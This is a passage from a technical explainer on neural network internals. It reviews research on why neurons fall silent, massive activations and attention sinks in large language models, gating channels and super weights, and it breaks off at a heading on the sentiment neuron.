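The trained networks behaved much as the formula suggests. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, stronger noise made the neurons' biases more negative and lengthened the tail of large positive sums. Many neurons came to detect edges or spots, like cells in the visual system, although the researchers judged the resemblance only by eye. They also trained a network of 10,000 neurons on images compressed to 256 numbers each. The share of active neurons in this network fell as the noise increased, and no neurons were dead. The network stayed sparse after the researchers phased out the noise, though some neurons died at the higher noise levels.

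In a similar network that classified the images, 66% of neurons were active after training without noise, and 45% were active after training with moderate noise. Accuracy was 93.4% without noise and 94.3% with it.

The effect also appeared in small versions of GPT-2 with three MLP layers. Adding noise before each MLP layer lowered the share of active neurons from 17%, 18% and 30% to 6%, 2% and 13%, with no significant loss of performance. Even without added noise, these shares were far below 50%, so something else had already silenced most of the neurons. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, however, noise lowered accuracy on new images from 82% to about 62%, and the apparent sparsity came from dead neurons.

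Bricken and colleagues propose that noise also explains sparse activity in the brain, where an estimated 15% of neurons fire at any given time. The usual explanation is that sparse activity saves energy, since electrical impulses use about 20% of the brain's supply. The researchers suggest that it exists mainly to handle noise and that lower energy use is an added benefit. Their experiments show that noise can produce sparsity in artificial networks without any penalty for energy use, but this doesn't establish why sparse activity evolved in the brain. Some noise in the brain also depends on neural activity, unlike the independent noise in these experiments. The 15% is the share of neurons firing at one moment, so it isn't directly comparable with T5's 2.7% per token.

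### Noise from large training steps

Standard training has its own source of noise, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) show in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that, for squared loss, SGD is equivalent to training on all the examples with random errors in the labels. These errors shrink as the loss falls. Large steps keep the noise strong because they make the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, which keeps the loss from falling.

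The noise affects a neuron's weights only through inputs that activate the neuron, since the gradient of those weights is zero on all other inputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise gradually shrinks these gradients except where the network needs them to fit the data. Each neuron would then be active on as few training examples as possible. Proofs of a similar effect exist only for a much simpler kind of network, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights.

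In experiments with DenseNet, a convolutional image classifier, typically 50–60% of the features in the last block were active after training with small steps and 10–20% after training with large ones. The data and architecture were the same, so the rarity of features in the images cannot explain this difference by itself. However, features whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 were counted as one, so part of the drop may come from duplicate features rather than silent ones.

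### Flat minima

At the end of training, the weights lie near a minimum of the loss. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. SGD tends to end in flat minima, and the common explanation is that its noise pushes the weights out of sharp ones.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that training's tendency to settle in flat minima leads to silent neurons. A small change in an early layer's weights slightly changes the input to later layers, so at a flat minimum the later layers must tolerate small input changes. A ReLU neuron whose sum is well below zero tolerates them perfectly, because they leave its activation at zero.

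A network could also become flatter by shrinking its weights or its gradients. In ViT, both the input weights of the MLP layers and the gradients with respect to the activations grew early in training, when activity fell most. In T5, those gradients shrank early, so the argument is weaker there.

A silent ReLU neuron is also insensitive, so experiments on ReLU networks cannot distinguish which of the two properties training favours. Peng and colleagues separated them with an artificial activation function that is flat over a stretch 3 units wide. Its value on that stretch is either 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero, and the stretch lies either just above or just below a weighted sum of zero. They trained a modified ViT on CIFAR-10 with each of the four combinations. In most layers, at least 70% of the activations ended up on the flat stretch, wherever it was. If the weighted sums are centred on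 zero before training, fewer than half of them start on that stretch.

Most of these neurons were therefore active but did not respond to small changes in their input. The noise explanation predicts this, because a flat stretch of the activation function blocks noise whatever the neuron's output there. An explanation based only on falling activations does not predict it.

The group later derived an exact equation. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, start from the gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's input weights. For an active ReLU neuron this is $g_i x$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the neuron's activation. For an inactive neuron it is zero. Let $G$ be the squared length of all these gradients in a layer, averaged over the training examples. Then

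$$\text{average number of active neurons} = \frac{G}{\mathbb{E}\big[g_i^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2 \,\big|\, i \text{ active}\big]}$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, $G$ equals a measure of curvature that the paper calls "augmented flatness", although a higher value means a sharper minimum. In transformers, which apply the same weights to every token, the equation holds if we treat each token as having its own copy of the weights.

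For example, if $G$ is 50 and each active neuron contributes 0.5 on average, 100 neurons are active. If $G$ doubles to 100 while the average contribution rises to 2, only 50 neurons are active.

Something like this happened in ViT. Its curvature rose during training, but the denominator rose faster, so fewer neurons were active. By this measure, the network became sparser as it moved to a sharper part of the loss, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that neurons fall silent because training moves toward flatter minima. The equation also holds regardless of why the neurons are silent, so it cannot identify the cause. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain theoretically why the two quantities change as they do.

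The theory did suggest ways to make networks sparser. The 2023 paper combined three changes. The first layer of defence against shrinking inputs was a lower limit on the scaling before each MLP layer; each token position also received its own trainable bias, and a function whose slope increases with the activation replaced ReLU. The researchers trained each version once, on ImageNet-1K images or on C4, a collection of web text:

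| Model | Version | Neurons active in training | Neurons active in testing | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-1K | Standard | 10.4% | 8.7% | 77.35% accuracy |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-1K | Modified | 4.6% | 5.5% | 76.77% accuracy |
| T5-Base, C4 | Standard | 30.2% | 29.9% | Loss of 4.88 |
| T5-Base, C4 | Modified | 15.3% | 18.0% | Loss of 4.78 |

The changes cut activity on test data by 36–40% with little or no loss in performance. But they altered several parts of the network at once, so the reduction is only indirect evidence for the flat-minima explanation. In the standard T5-Base, 29.9% of neurons are active, compared with 2.7% in the one that Li and colleagues trained, so the same architecture can evidently reach very different levels of sparsity.

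### Rare features and superposition

The rare-features explanation is based on the data, whereas noise and flatness concern how networks train. Most things that a network could usefully detect, such as a dog in an image or a mention of a particular chemical, are absent from most inputs, so a neuron that detects one of them should be silent most of the time.

Rarity also lets features share neurons, which is the idea behind superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer hidden numbers $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

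$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The smallest case has two features, each either 0 or 1, and one hidden number. With $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is present, the hidden number is 1 and the network recovers (1, 0). If only the second is present, the hidden number is −1 and the network recovers (0, 1). If both are present, they cancel, and the network wrongly returns (0, 0).

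The error from sharing depends on how often this collision happens. Two independent features that are each present on 1% of inputs occur together on 0.01% of them. A collision adds 2 to the squared error, so the average error is 0.0002. If the network instead gave the hidden number to one feature and always guessed 0.01 for the other, the average error would be 0.0099, about 50 times as large. If each feature is present on half of all inputs, collisions occur 25% of the time and sharing gives an average error of 0.5, while dropping one feature and always guessing 0.5 for it gives 0.25. Sharing therefore produces less error than dropping a feature when independent features are rare, and more when they are common. It also produces more when the features usually occur together, however rare they are.

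Rare features keep neurons silent, but superposition makes neurons active more often because each one responds to several features. A neuron that responds to any of five independent features, each present on 1% of inputs, is active on about 4.9% of inputs. With 50 such features, it would be active on about 39%.

Real features differ in how common they are. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) gave five features different frequencies and compressed them into two hidden numbers. When the most important features were also the most common, each tended to get its own hidden number, while rarer features shared. When the most important features were the rarest, every feature the network kept was in a shared position. When all five were equally important, the network left out the most common ones, which Jain could not explain. One reader suggested that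 a common feature takes up room that could hold several rare ones.

### Why some neurons stay dense

If rare features produce silent neurons, features present in every input should produce neurons that are almost always active. In *Diffusion 1*, a blog article from January 2026, Liu trained a small convolutional network on 100 images to remove added noise. Each image was a row of 128 brightness values with "lighting" and sometimes a "dog". The lighting was a constant added to every value, and its strength differed between images. The dog was a narrow bump at a random position, and each image had a 20% chance of containing one.

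The first block of the network had eight units. One responded only to the lighting, two responded only to the dog, one responded to both, and four were dead. Every image has some lighting, so a unit that measures it has a value to output for every image, while a dog detector can stay silent on about four images in five. The deeper blocks had no units that responded only to lighting, but they had several that responded only to the dog and several that responded to both.

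This could explain why a few neurons in T5's first layer were active far more often than the rest. But the example is tiny and doesn't isolate rarity as the cause. Liu trained the network to remove noise, which can itself silence neurons, and used only one frequency for the dog. A more direct test would be to raise that frequency while keeping the noise fixed. If rarity is the cause, the dog units should become active more often.

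### Testing the explanations against each other

Networks also become sparse on random images, which contain no recurring objects to detect. This is the main evidence that rare features don't fully explain silent neurons.

The 2026 experiments by Peng and colleagues support the same conclusion. A standard ViT-Base had 8.7% of its neurons active on ImageNet-1K and 9.2% on a more varied sample of 43 million captioned images from the web. The researchers conclude that architecture and size largely determine the usual level of sparsity. With their modifications, the shares were 5.5% and 7.5%. The researchers suggest that varied data need more active neurons, which limits how sparse a network can become when training strongly encourages sparsity. The comparison is rough because the two models also had different training objectives.

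Explanations based on training have a different gap, since they predict how many neurons will be silent but not which ones will respond to a given input. A general preference for flat minima doesn't explain why a particular unit responds to dogs. The noise explanation comes closest. It predicts that neurons will specialise in distinct patterns with high variance, and the edge detectors in Bricken's networks fit that prediction, but the patterns themselves come from the images.

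Sigmoid networks help separate the gradient argument from the noise explanation. The sigmoid function is flat at both ends, so a neuron can block noise by being fully on or fully off. Consistent with this, Bricken and colleagues found that noise did not make sigmoid networks sparse. The gradient argument predicts the downward shift in the sigmoid version of BERT, but this kind of noise seems unlikely to have caused it. However, the two groups used very different networks.

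Noise and flatness are harder to tell apart, because noise is one reason training finds flat minima. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) come close to separating them in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*. They used gradient descent on all the training examples at once, which removes the randomness of SGD. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The distance shrinks only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, so large steps rule out sharp minima even without noise.

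The networks trained with large steps developed neurons that were active on very few inputs but had large weights. Curvature is an average over the training examples, so a neuron that is active on few of them adds little to it. A neuron active on one example in 10,000 can have an output weight 100 times that of an always-active neuron and add about the same curvature. Flatness can therefore favour rarely active neurons even without noise, at least in networks with one hidden layer.

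These networks predicted poorly, with a mean squared error of about 1.105. A penalty on large weights prevented the pattern and reduced the error to about 0.055. Many networks are trained with such a penalty, so the extreme form of the pattern may be uncommon in practice. Where it occurs, a neuron that is silent on almost every input can dominate the output on the few inputs that activate it, and its average activity would not show this.

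## Massive activations and the single weights that produce them

Most neurons in T5 are inactive on most inputs. By contrast, the largest values in a transformer appear in every text and hardly change from one text to the next. A few MLP neurons produce these values in channels of the residual stream.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave short sentences to LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 4,096 channels, and recorded the residual stream in a middle layer. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values were far larger than the rest. The largest was about 2,000, which is 10,000 times the median size of 0.2. Across models, such values can be 100,000 times larger than others. The researchers call a value a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

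In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations were always in channels 1415 and 2533. They appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so a text with neither had only two of them. LLaMA2-13B had them in channels 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

### Constants that the model needs

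To find out what the values do, Sun and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run normally. They then measured average accuracy on five question-answering tests and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to guessing among five equally likely tokens.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
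|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting four values to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B's performance, while setting four median-sized values to zero had no effect. Replacing the original four with their means, which removes any differences between texts, did almost no harm. So the model needs these values but not any information they carry about the text, much as the network with four neurons needed the constant 8 from neuron C.

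The sizes of the massive activations also vary little from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the mean, while a median-sized activation averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The test fixed the sizes of the massive activations but not their positions, so it left any information in their positions intact. In LLaMA2-7B, the second pair still marks the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, the position is always the first token, so it carries no information either.

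RMSNorm probably explains much of the damage from zeroing. With 2,557 in one channel and −1,507 in the other, the root mean square over 4,096 channels is about 46. If we ignore the learned gains, RMSNorm turns the two values into about 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004. Setting the two large values to zero makes the root mean square much smaller, so thousands of ordinary channels that are normally near zero after RMSNorm become large. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing.

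Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. Setting the values to their means was again almost harmless, but the effect of zeroing varied enormously:

| Model | Original perplexity | Perplexity with massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
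| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Massive activations thus act as constants in all these models, but only some depend on them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell the two groups apart. Zeroing the activations tended to do more harm in models where their values rise quickly in the first few layers, stay level and fall quickly at the end, but Gemma-7B was an exception. The team found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

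Some vision transformers also have massive activations. Sun and colleagues found them in versions of CLIP and DINOv2, but not in MAE. In CLIP, as in the language models, setting these activations to zero greatly reduced accuracy, while setting them to their mean had a negligible effect. A later version of DINOv2 adds four "register" tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image, and in its largest model the massive activations occur in one of these tokens. Replacing all register values in every layer with their averages left that model's ImageNet accuracy at 87.0%, so the registers also behave like constants.

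### Injection, persistence and cancellation

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) investigates where these large values come from by following them through several Llama and Qwen models. This New York University group, which is separate from the 2024 one, calls the values "spikes". It counts each attention layer and each MLP layer as a separate block, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks.

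The process has three steps:

1. **Injection.** One or two early blocks write huge values to the spike channels. In Llama 2 7B, this is block 4, the MLP layer of the second transformer layer. Before it, the affected tokens have values of ordinary size.
2. **Persistence.** Each later block adds its output to the residual stream. In the spike channels, these additions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, so the total hardly changes.
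3. **Cancellation.** One or a few late blocks write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, block 62 does this.

The spike therefore lasts through most of the network without any block renewing it. Other models follow the same pattern. Qwen3 14B, with 80 blocks, injects its spike in block 14 and cancels it in block 79. Qwen2.5 7B, with 56 blocks, injects its spike in blocks 8 and 10 and cancels it in blocks 54 and 55. The cancellation is a clear case of the deletion that Elhage and colleagues had suspected from neurons' weights.

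### The quadratic amplifier

An MLP layer produces a spike by turning an ordinary input into an enormous output for a few tokens but not for the others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces this to the product inside each SwiGLU neuron.

Let $h$ be the layer's input after RMSNorm. Neuron $i$ has activation $\text{Swish}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)$. For large positive numbers, Swish returns almost exactly what it receives, so the activation is approximately

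$$a_i \approx (g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h)$$

The neuron multiplies this by its output weight $v_{ik}$ and adds the result to channel $k$. Summing over neurons gives

$$y_k \approx \sum_i v_{ik}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^\top S_k\, h$$

where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the layer's weights. Any such expression can also be written as a sum of squares, $\sum_m \lambda_m (s_m \cdot h)^2$, in which the $s_m$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 (the eigenvectors of $S_k$) and the $\lambda_m$ are their strengths (the eigenvalues). In Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest in the spike channels, but not in others. For a spike channel, one term is therefore enough:

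$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

One term dominates because certain neurons have unusually large output weights to the spike channels, and their vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. If $g_i = a\,s$ and $u_i = b\,s$ for one such neuron, its activation is $ab\,(s \cdot h)^2$, which is then multiplied by the large output weight.

RMSNorm fixes the length of $h$. If we treat the learned gains as part of the weights that follow, then $\lVert h\rVert^2 = d$, where $d$ is the number of channels. With $\theta$ as the angle between $h$ and $s$, the dot product $s \cdot h$ equals $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, so

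$$y_k \approx \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The output depends only on the direction of the input. In Llama 2 7B, where $d$ = 4,096, a token with a cosine of 0.5 to the trigger direction $s$ gets an output of 4,096 × 0.25 × λ = 1,024λ. For a random direction, the squared cosine averages 1/4,096, so the output averages about λ, roughly a thousand times smaller.

The spike channels of a model share nearly the same trigger direction, which explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Suppose two channels have eigenvalues of 2 and −1.2. A cosine of 0.5 gives them values of 2,048 and −1,229, while a cosine of 0.4 gives them values of 1,311 and −786, which are in the same ratio.

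Gated layers make this amplification efficient, but spikes can arise without them. The New York group trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU layers, and its largest value was 3,818. With ordinary GELU layers, the largest value was 3,369. The largest value still reached 688 when a single linear map, which cannot square its input, replaced each MLP layer, because the values grew gradually over many layers.

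### Why the first token triggers it

In all seven models that the New York group tested, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a spike when placed at the start of a text. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training. Tokens that produced a spike at the start rarely did so later in a text.

This happens because a language model's attention layer lets each token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, and the first token has no earlier ones. Its attention output is therefore always the same linear function of its own normalised vector. Training can shape this function to turn nearly any first token's vector towards the trigger direction before it reaches the MLP layer that produces the spike.

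Full stops and line breaks can spike much as the first token does. The first layers' RMSNorm gains enlarge the vectors of these tokens much more than those of other tokens, and several attention heads then make them attend mainly to themselves. This leaves them nearly as isolated as the first token, so they go through a similar transformation. This doesn't fully explain LLaMA2-7B, where only the first full stop or line break spikes. If these tokens attend to themselves regardless of context, later full stops should spike too.

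The 2024 paper suggests that the first token is a convenient place for a constant because every later token can attend to it. Full stops and words such as "of" carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little. This explanation of why training might favour such weights is compatible with the mechanical account of how they work.

### Attention sinks

The tokens with spikes also receive a large share of the model's attention. An attention head scores each position that the current token can attend to by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from that position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values". An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that gets much of the weight even when its token is irrelevant.

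RMSNorm connects the two phenomena. After normalisation, tokens with spikes have a few large channels in nearly fixed proportions and almost nothing else, so these tokens become nearly identical vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between them approaches 1 after the injection. Their keys are therefore nearly identical too, and a head can learn queries that match them.

Sun and colleagues (2024) found that attention scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. A small difference in scores can give one token most of the attention. If the first token has a score of 1 and 20 other tokens each have a score of −3, softmax gives the first token about 73% of the weight.

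The researchers found that the sink tokens' contribution to the attention output in LLaMA2-7B was also nearly constant across positions and texts, so it works like a bias.

They then gave the model such a constant directly by training a small GPT-2 in which each head had an extra key and value that did not come from any token. This model performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues later tested the remedy on a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model and concluded that whether it works depends on the model.

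### Training models without spikes or sinks

Sinks and spikes occur at the same position, and a plausible mechanism links them, but that doesn't prove that sinks need spikes. To test whether they do, the New York group trained versions of its model from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The "sink ratio" is the share of attention heads in which one position in the first half of a text gets more than 30% of the attention on average.

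| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm on outputs, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
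| Gate on each head, based on the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, with a fixed setting | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

The versions with altered normalisation had much smaller spikes. An extra RMSNorm limits how much a block can add to the stream. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so one huge channel no longer shrinks the others. These models still used the first token as a sink, and they had about as many sinks as the unaltered version, or more. Spikes are therefore only one way to make a sink.

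Training only on later positions had the opposite effect. Spikes became ten times as large and most sinks disappeared. The group concludes that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, since a head that focuses on nearby words can send its unused attention to the first token. This evidence is weaker than the normalisation results because the researchers measured the sink ratio on texts of only 64 tokens, and the model had never been trained to predict at such early positions.

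The gates are a better clue to what sinks are for. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number, so it can reduce the output of a head that has nothing useful to contribute. When this number depended on the current token's vector, the sinks and spikes nearly vanished. A fixed number roughly halved the largest value but left most of the sinks. Sinks therefore seem to substitute for a gate that depends on the text, because a head that sends its attention to a constant token contributes little else.

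None of these changes made the model worse at predicting text, so the 46% sink ratio and the largest value of 3,818 were not necessary for this performance. Each comparison appears to rest on a single training run, and 100 billion tokens is far less than current models of this size are trained on. The result also covers only models trained with the new design from the start.

### One layer

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, reduced sinks in an already trained model, Qwen3-4B. They zeroed some of the first token's channels, those with the largest RMSNorm gains, at the input to each attention layer after the spike. Zeroing 10% of the channels raised average accuracy on five tests slightly, from 64.43% to 64.91%, but zeroing all the channels lowered it to 37.89%. When they fine-tuned the model with all the channels at zero, accuracy was 62.24%, so training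 can make up for most of the loss. This fits the New York group's finding that models can do without sinks if they learn to do so from the start.

The main claim of Shi and colleagues (May 2026) is that massive activations emerge in a single layer of each model. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the first token's values grow several hundredfold. The token's vector then keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, regardless of the text.

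This agrees with the New York account on the main points: an early MLP layer produces the spike, and the residual stream preserves it. The May paper also examines RMSNorm more closely. At layer 7, much of the first token's size is in channels with large gains, so RMSNorm enlarges that token more than others before the MLP layer acts. The quadratic formula does not show this step because it treats the gains as part of the MLP weights.

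The two papers differ on whether one layer is always enough. The New York group found two injecting blocks in Qwen2.5 7B, and Owen and colleagues saw several stepwise increases in Falcon-2-11B, so a single layer seems to be common but not universal. The May paper also reports some sink behaviour in the attention part of layer 7, which runs before the MLP layer that creates the spike, and this is further evidence that a sink can exist without a spike.

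### One gating channel

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger from a layer to one channel of its input. In Llama-3.2-1B, the spike comes from the MLP in the second transformer layer. When the researchers fed the model five random tokens, the MLP's input for the first token was 8.8 in channel 894 and less than 2 in every other channel. For the other four tokens, channel 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. The MLP's output for the first token can reach about 400.

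To test whether the channel causes the spike, they gave the layer random numbers and swapped the largest into channel 894. This produced massive activations in the output, but swapping the same number into channel 0 or 1742 did not.

The explanation again depends on a square. Write the input as a value $x$ in the gating channel $c$ plus everything else, and let $x$ grow. For neuron $j$, the two weighted sums are approximately $g_{jc}\,x$ and $u_{jc}\,x$. If $g_{jc}$ is positive, Swish passes the first sum through almost unchanged, and the activation is approximately $g_{jc}\,u_{jc}\,x^2$. If $g_{jc}$ is negative, Swish returns almost zero. The layer's output is therefore

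$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\, g_{jc} > 0} g_{jc}\,u_{jc}\,v_j$$

plus terms that grow more slowly than $x^2$. In Llama-3.2-1B, one neuron, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the total when each term's size is squared. Its output vector $v_j$ has most of its size in a few channels, so the layer's output does too. The difference between tokens is large because 8.8 squared is about 77, while 1.0 squared is 1.

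Mao and colleagues found a gating channel in all six models that they examined:

| Model | Transformer layer | Gating channel | Direction that triggers the spike | Main neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | Positive | 1417 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | Positive | 10411, 7890 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | Negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | Negative | 11696, 1368 |
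| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | Negative | 0, 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | Positive | 2427, 198 |

Layer numbers start at 1, and channel and neuron numbers start at 0. For LLaMA-2-7B, the October paper, the New York group and the original 2024 study all trace the massive activations to the second layer.

Mao and colleagues present their account as a correction to the New York one, which assumes that Swish barely changes the gate values of spike tokens. If so, the values before and after Swish would have a cosine similarity and a ratio of lengths close to 1. This holds approximately in only one of the six models, LLaMA-2-7B, where the figures were 0.97 and 0.81. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they were 0.23 and 0.16.

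The two formulas are closer than this comparison suggests. It covers all neurons in the layer, but a spike needs large positive gate values only in the few neurons that produce it. If the trigger direction $s$ lies almost entirely along one channel, then $s \cdot h$ is close to $x$, and $\lambda(s \cdot h)^2$ is close to $\lambda x^2$. The gating channel would then be a special case of the quadratic amplifier. If both accounts are right about LLaMA-2-7B, its trigger direction should point largely along channel 310.

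A further experiment complicates the idea of a gate. The researchers set channel 894 of the first token to different values and measured the share of attention this token received in the next layer, averaged over heads and positions. The share was 0.89 at the channel's normal value of 8.8. It stayed near 0.89 for every setting down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below, far outside the range the channel took for the other tokens. The channel can therefore weaken the sink, but the sink does not depend on the channel's normal high value. The 0.46 is hard to interpret without the sentence lengths. Early tokens have few others to attend to, so evenly spread attention would already give the first token an average share of 0.29 in a ten-token sentence.

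### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues reported that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. They traced massive activations to such "super weights" in the matrix that holds the neurons' output vectors. A super weight is one coordinate of one neuron's output vector $v_i$, and it controls how much of that neuron's activation reaches one channel.

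In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag checked this claim in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They first ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so on every passage and only 58 did so on at least one, so super weights are a stable property of the model.

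The researchers then set a few weights to zero in each of ten models. In five models they chose the weights that Yu and colleagues had located by looking for activation spikes, and in the other five they chose the two largest weights. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy accuracy before and after |
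|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Spikes | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | Spikes | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Spikes | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Spikes | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Spikes | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Size | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Size | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
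| Llama-3.2-1B | Size | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Size | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Size | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The first five rows confirm the original claim, and in Mistral-7B one weight out of about seven billion was enough. OLMo-7B still answered many questions correctly because choosing among four fixed answers is easier than producing text.

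The last five rows don't establish Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that the effect does not apply to all language models, because the method of choosing the weights changed along with the models. These models may have super weights that are not their largest weights. Llama-3.2-1B probably does, since setting its massive activations to zero raised its perplexity from 9.07 to 6,249 in tests by Owen and colleagues, and Mao's group traced its spike to a single neuron. The table does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing them from Qwen2.5-1.5B made no difference.

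The July study also asked whether training only the most important weights is an efficient way to improve a model. The researchers trained different sets of weights on ARC-Easy and kept all the others fixed:

| Weights trained | Number | OLMo-1B accuracy | OLMo-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
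| "Super weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | About 36,864 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random weights in the same matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% | Not tested |
| Low-rank update to the same matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% | Not tested |
| Low-rank update to the attention layers | 2.1 million | 66.88% | 77.3% |

A low-rank update, or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, so that all its weights change together. LoRA worked well. Training random weights also worked well, but only one run tested this. Training the supposed super weights reduced both models to chance performance.

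The label "super weights" is doubtful in this experiment. According to the paper's description of the training, the experiment used the largest weights, but according to its limitations section, it used the locations from activation spikes. Only 58 weights in OLMo-1B ever produced the largest spike on a passage, so most of the 4,096 weights could not have been super weights in that sense.

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse to changing these weights without adjusting the rest of the layer. The size of the changes may also matter. All the training runs used the same learning rate, and more than a third of the trained weights changed by over 10%. If a weight controls a massive activation, changing the weight by 10% shifts that activation by about 10% on every text. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B normally varies by 6%. A much lower learning rate might have avoided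 the collapse.

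## The sentiment neuron and the removal of units from image classifiers

The "sentiment neuron" is the best-known early example of a dominant unit in a language model. Its value rises and falls with the mood of the text, whereas massive activations barely change from one text to the next. This neuron and similar units in image classifiers led to a dispute, mostly between 2017 and 2020, over whether a network needs the units that people can interpret.

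### One unit that tracks sentiment

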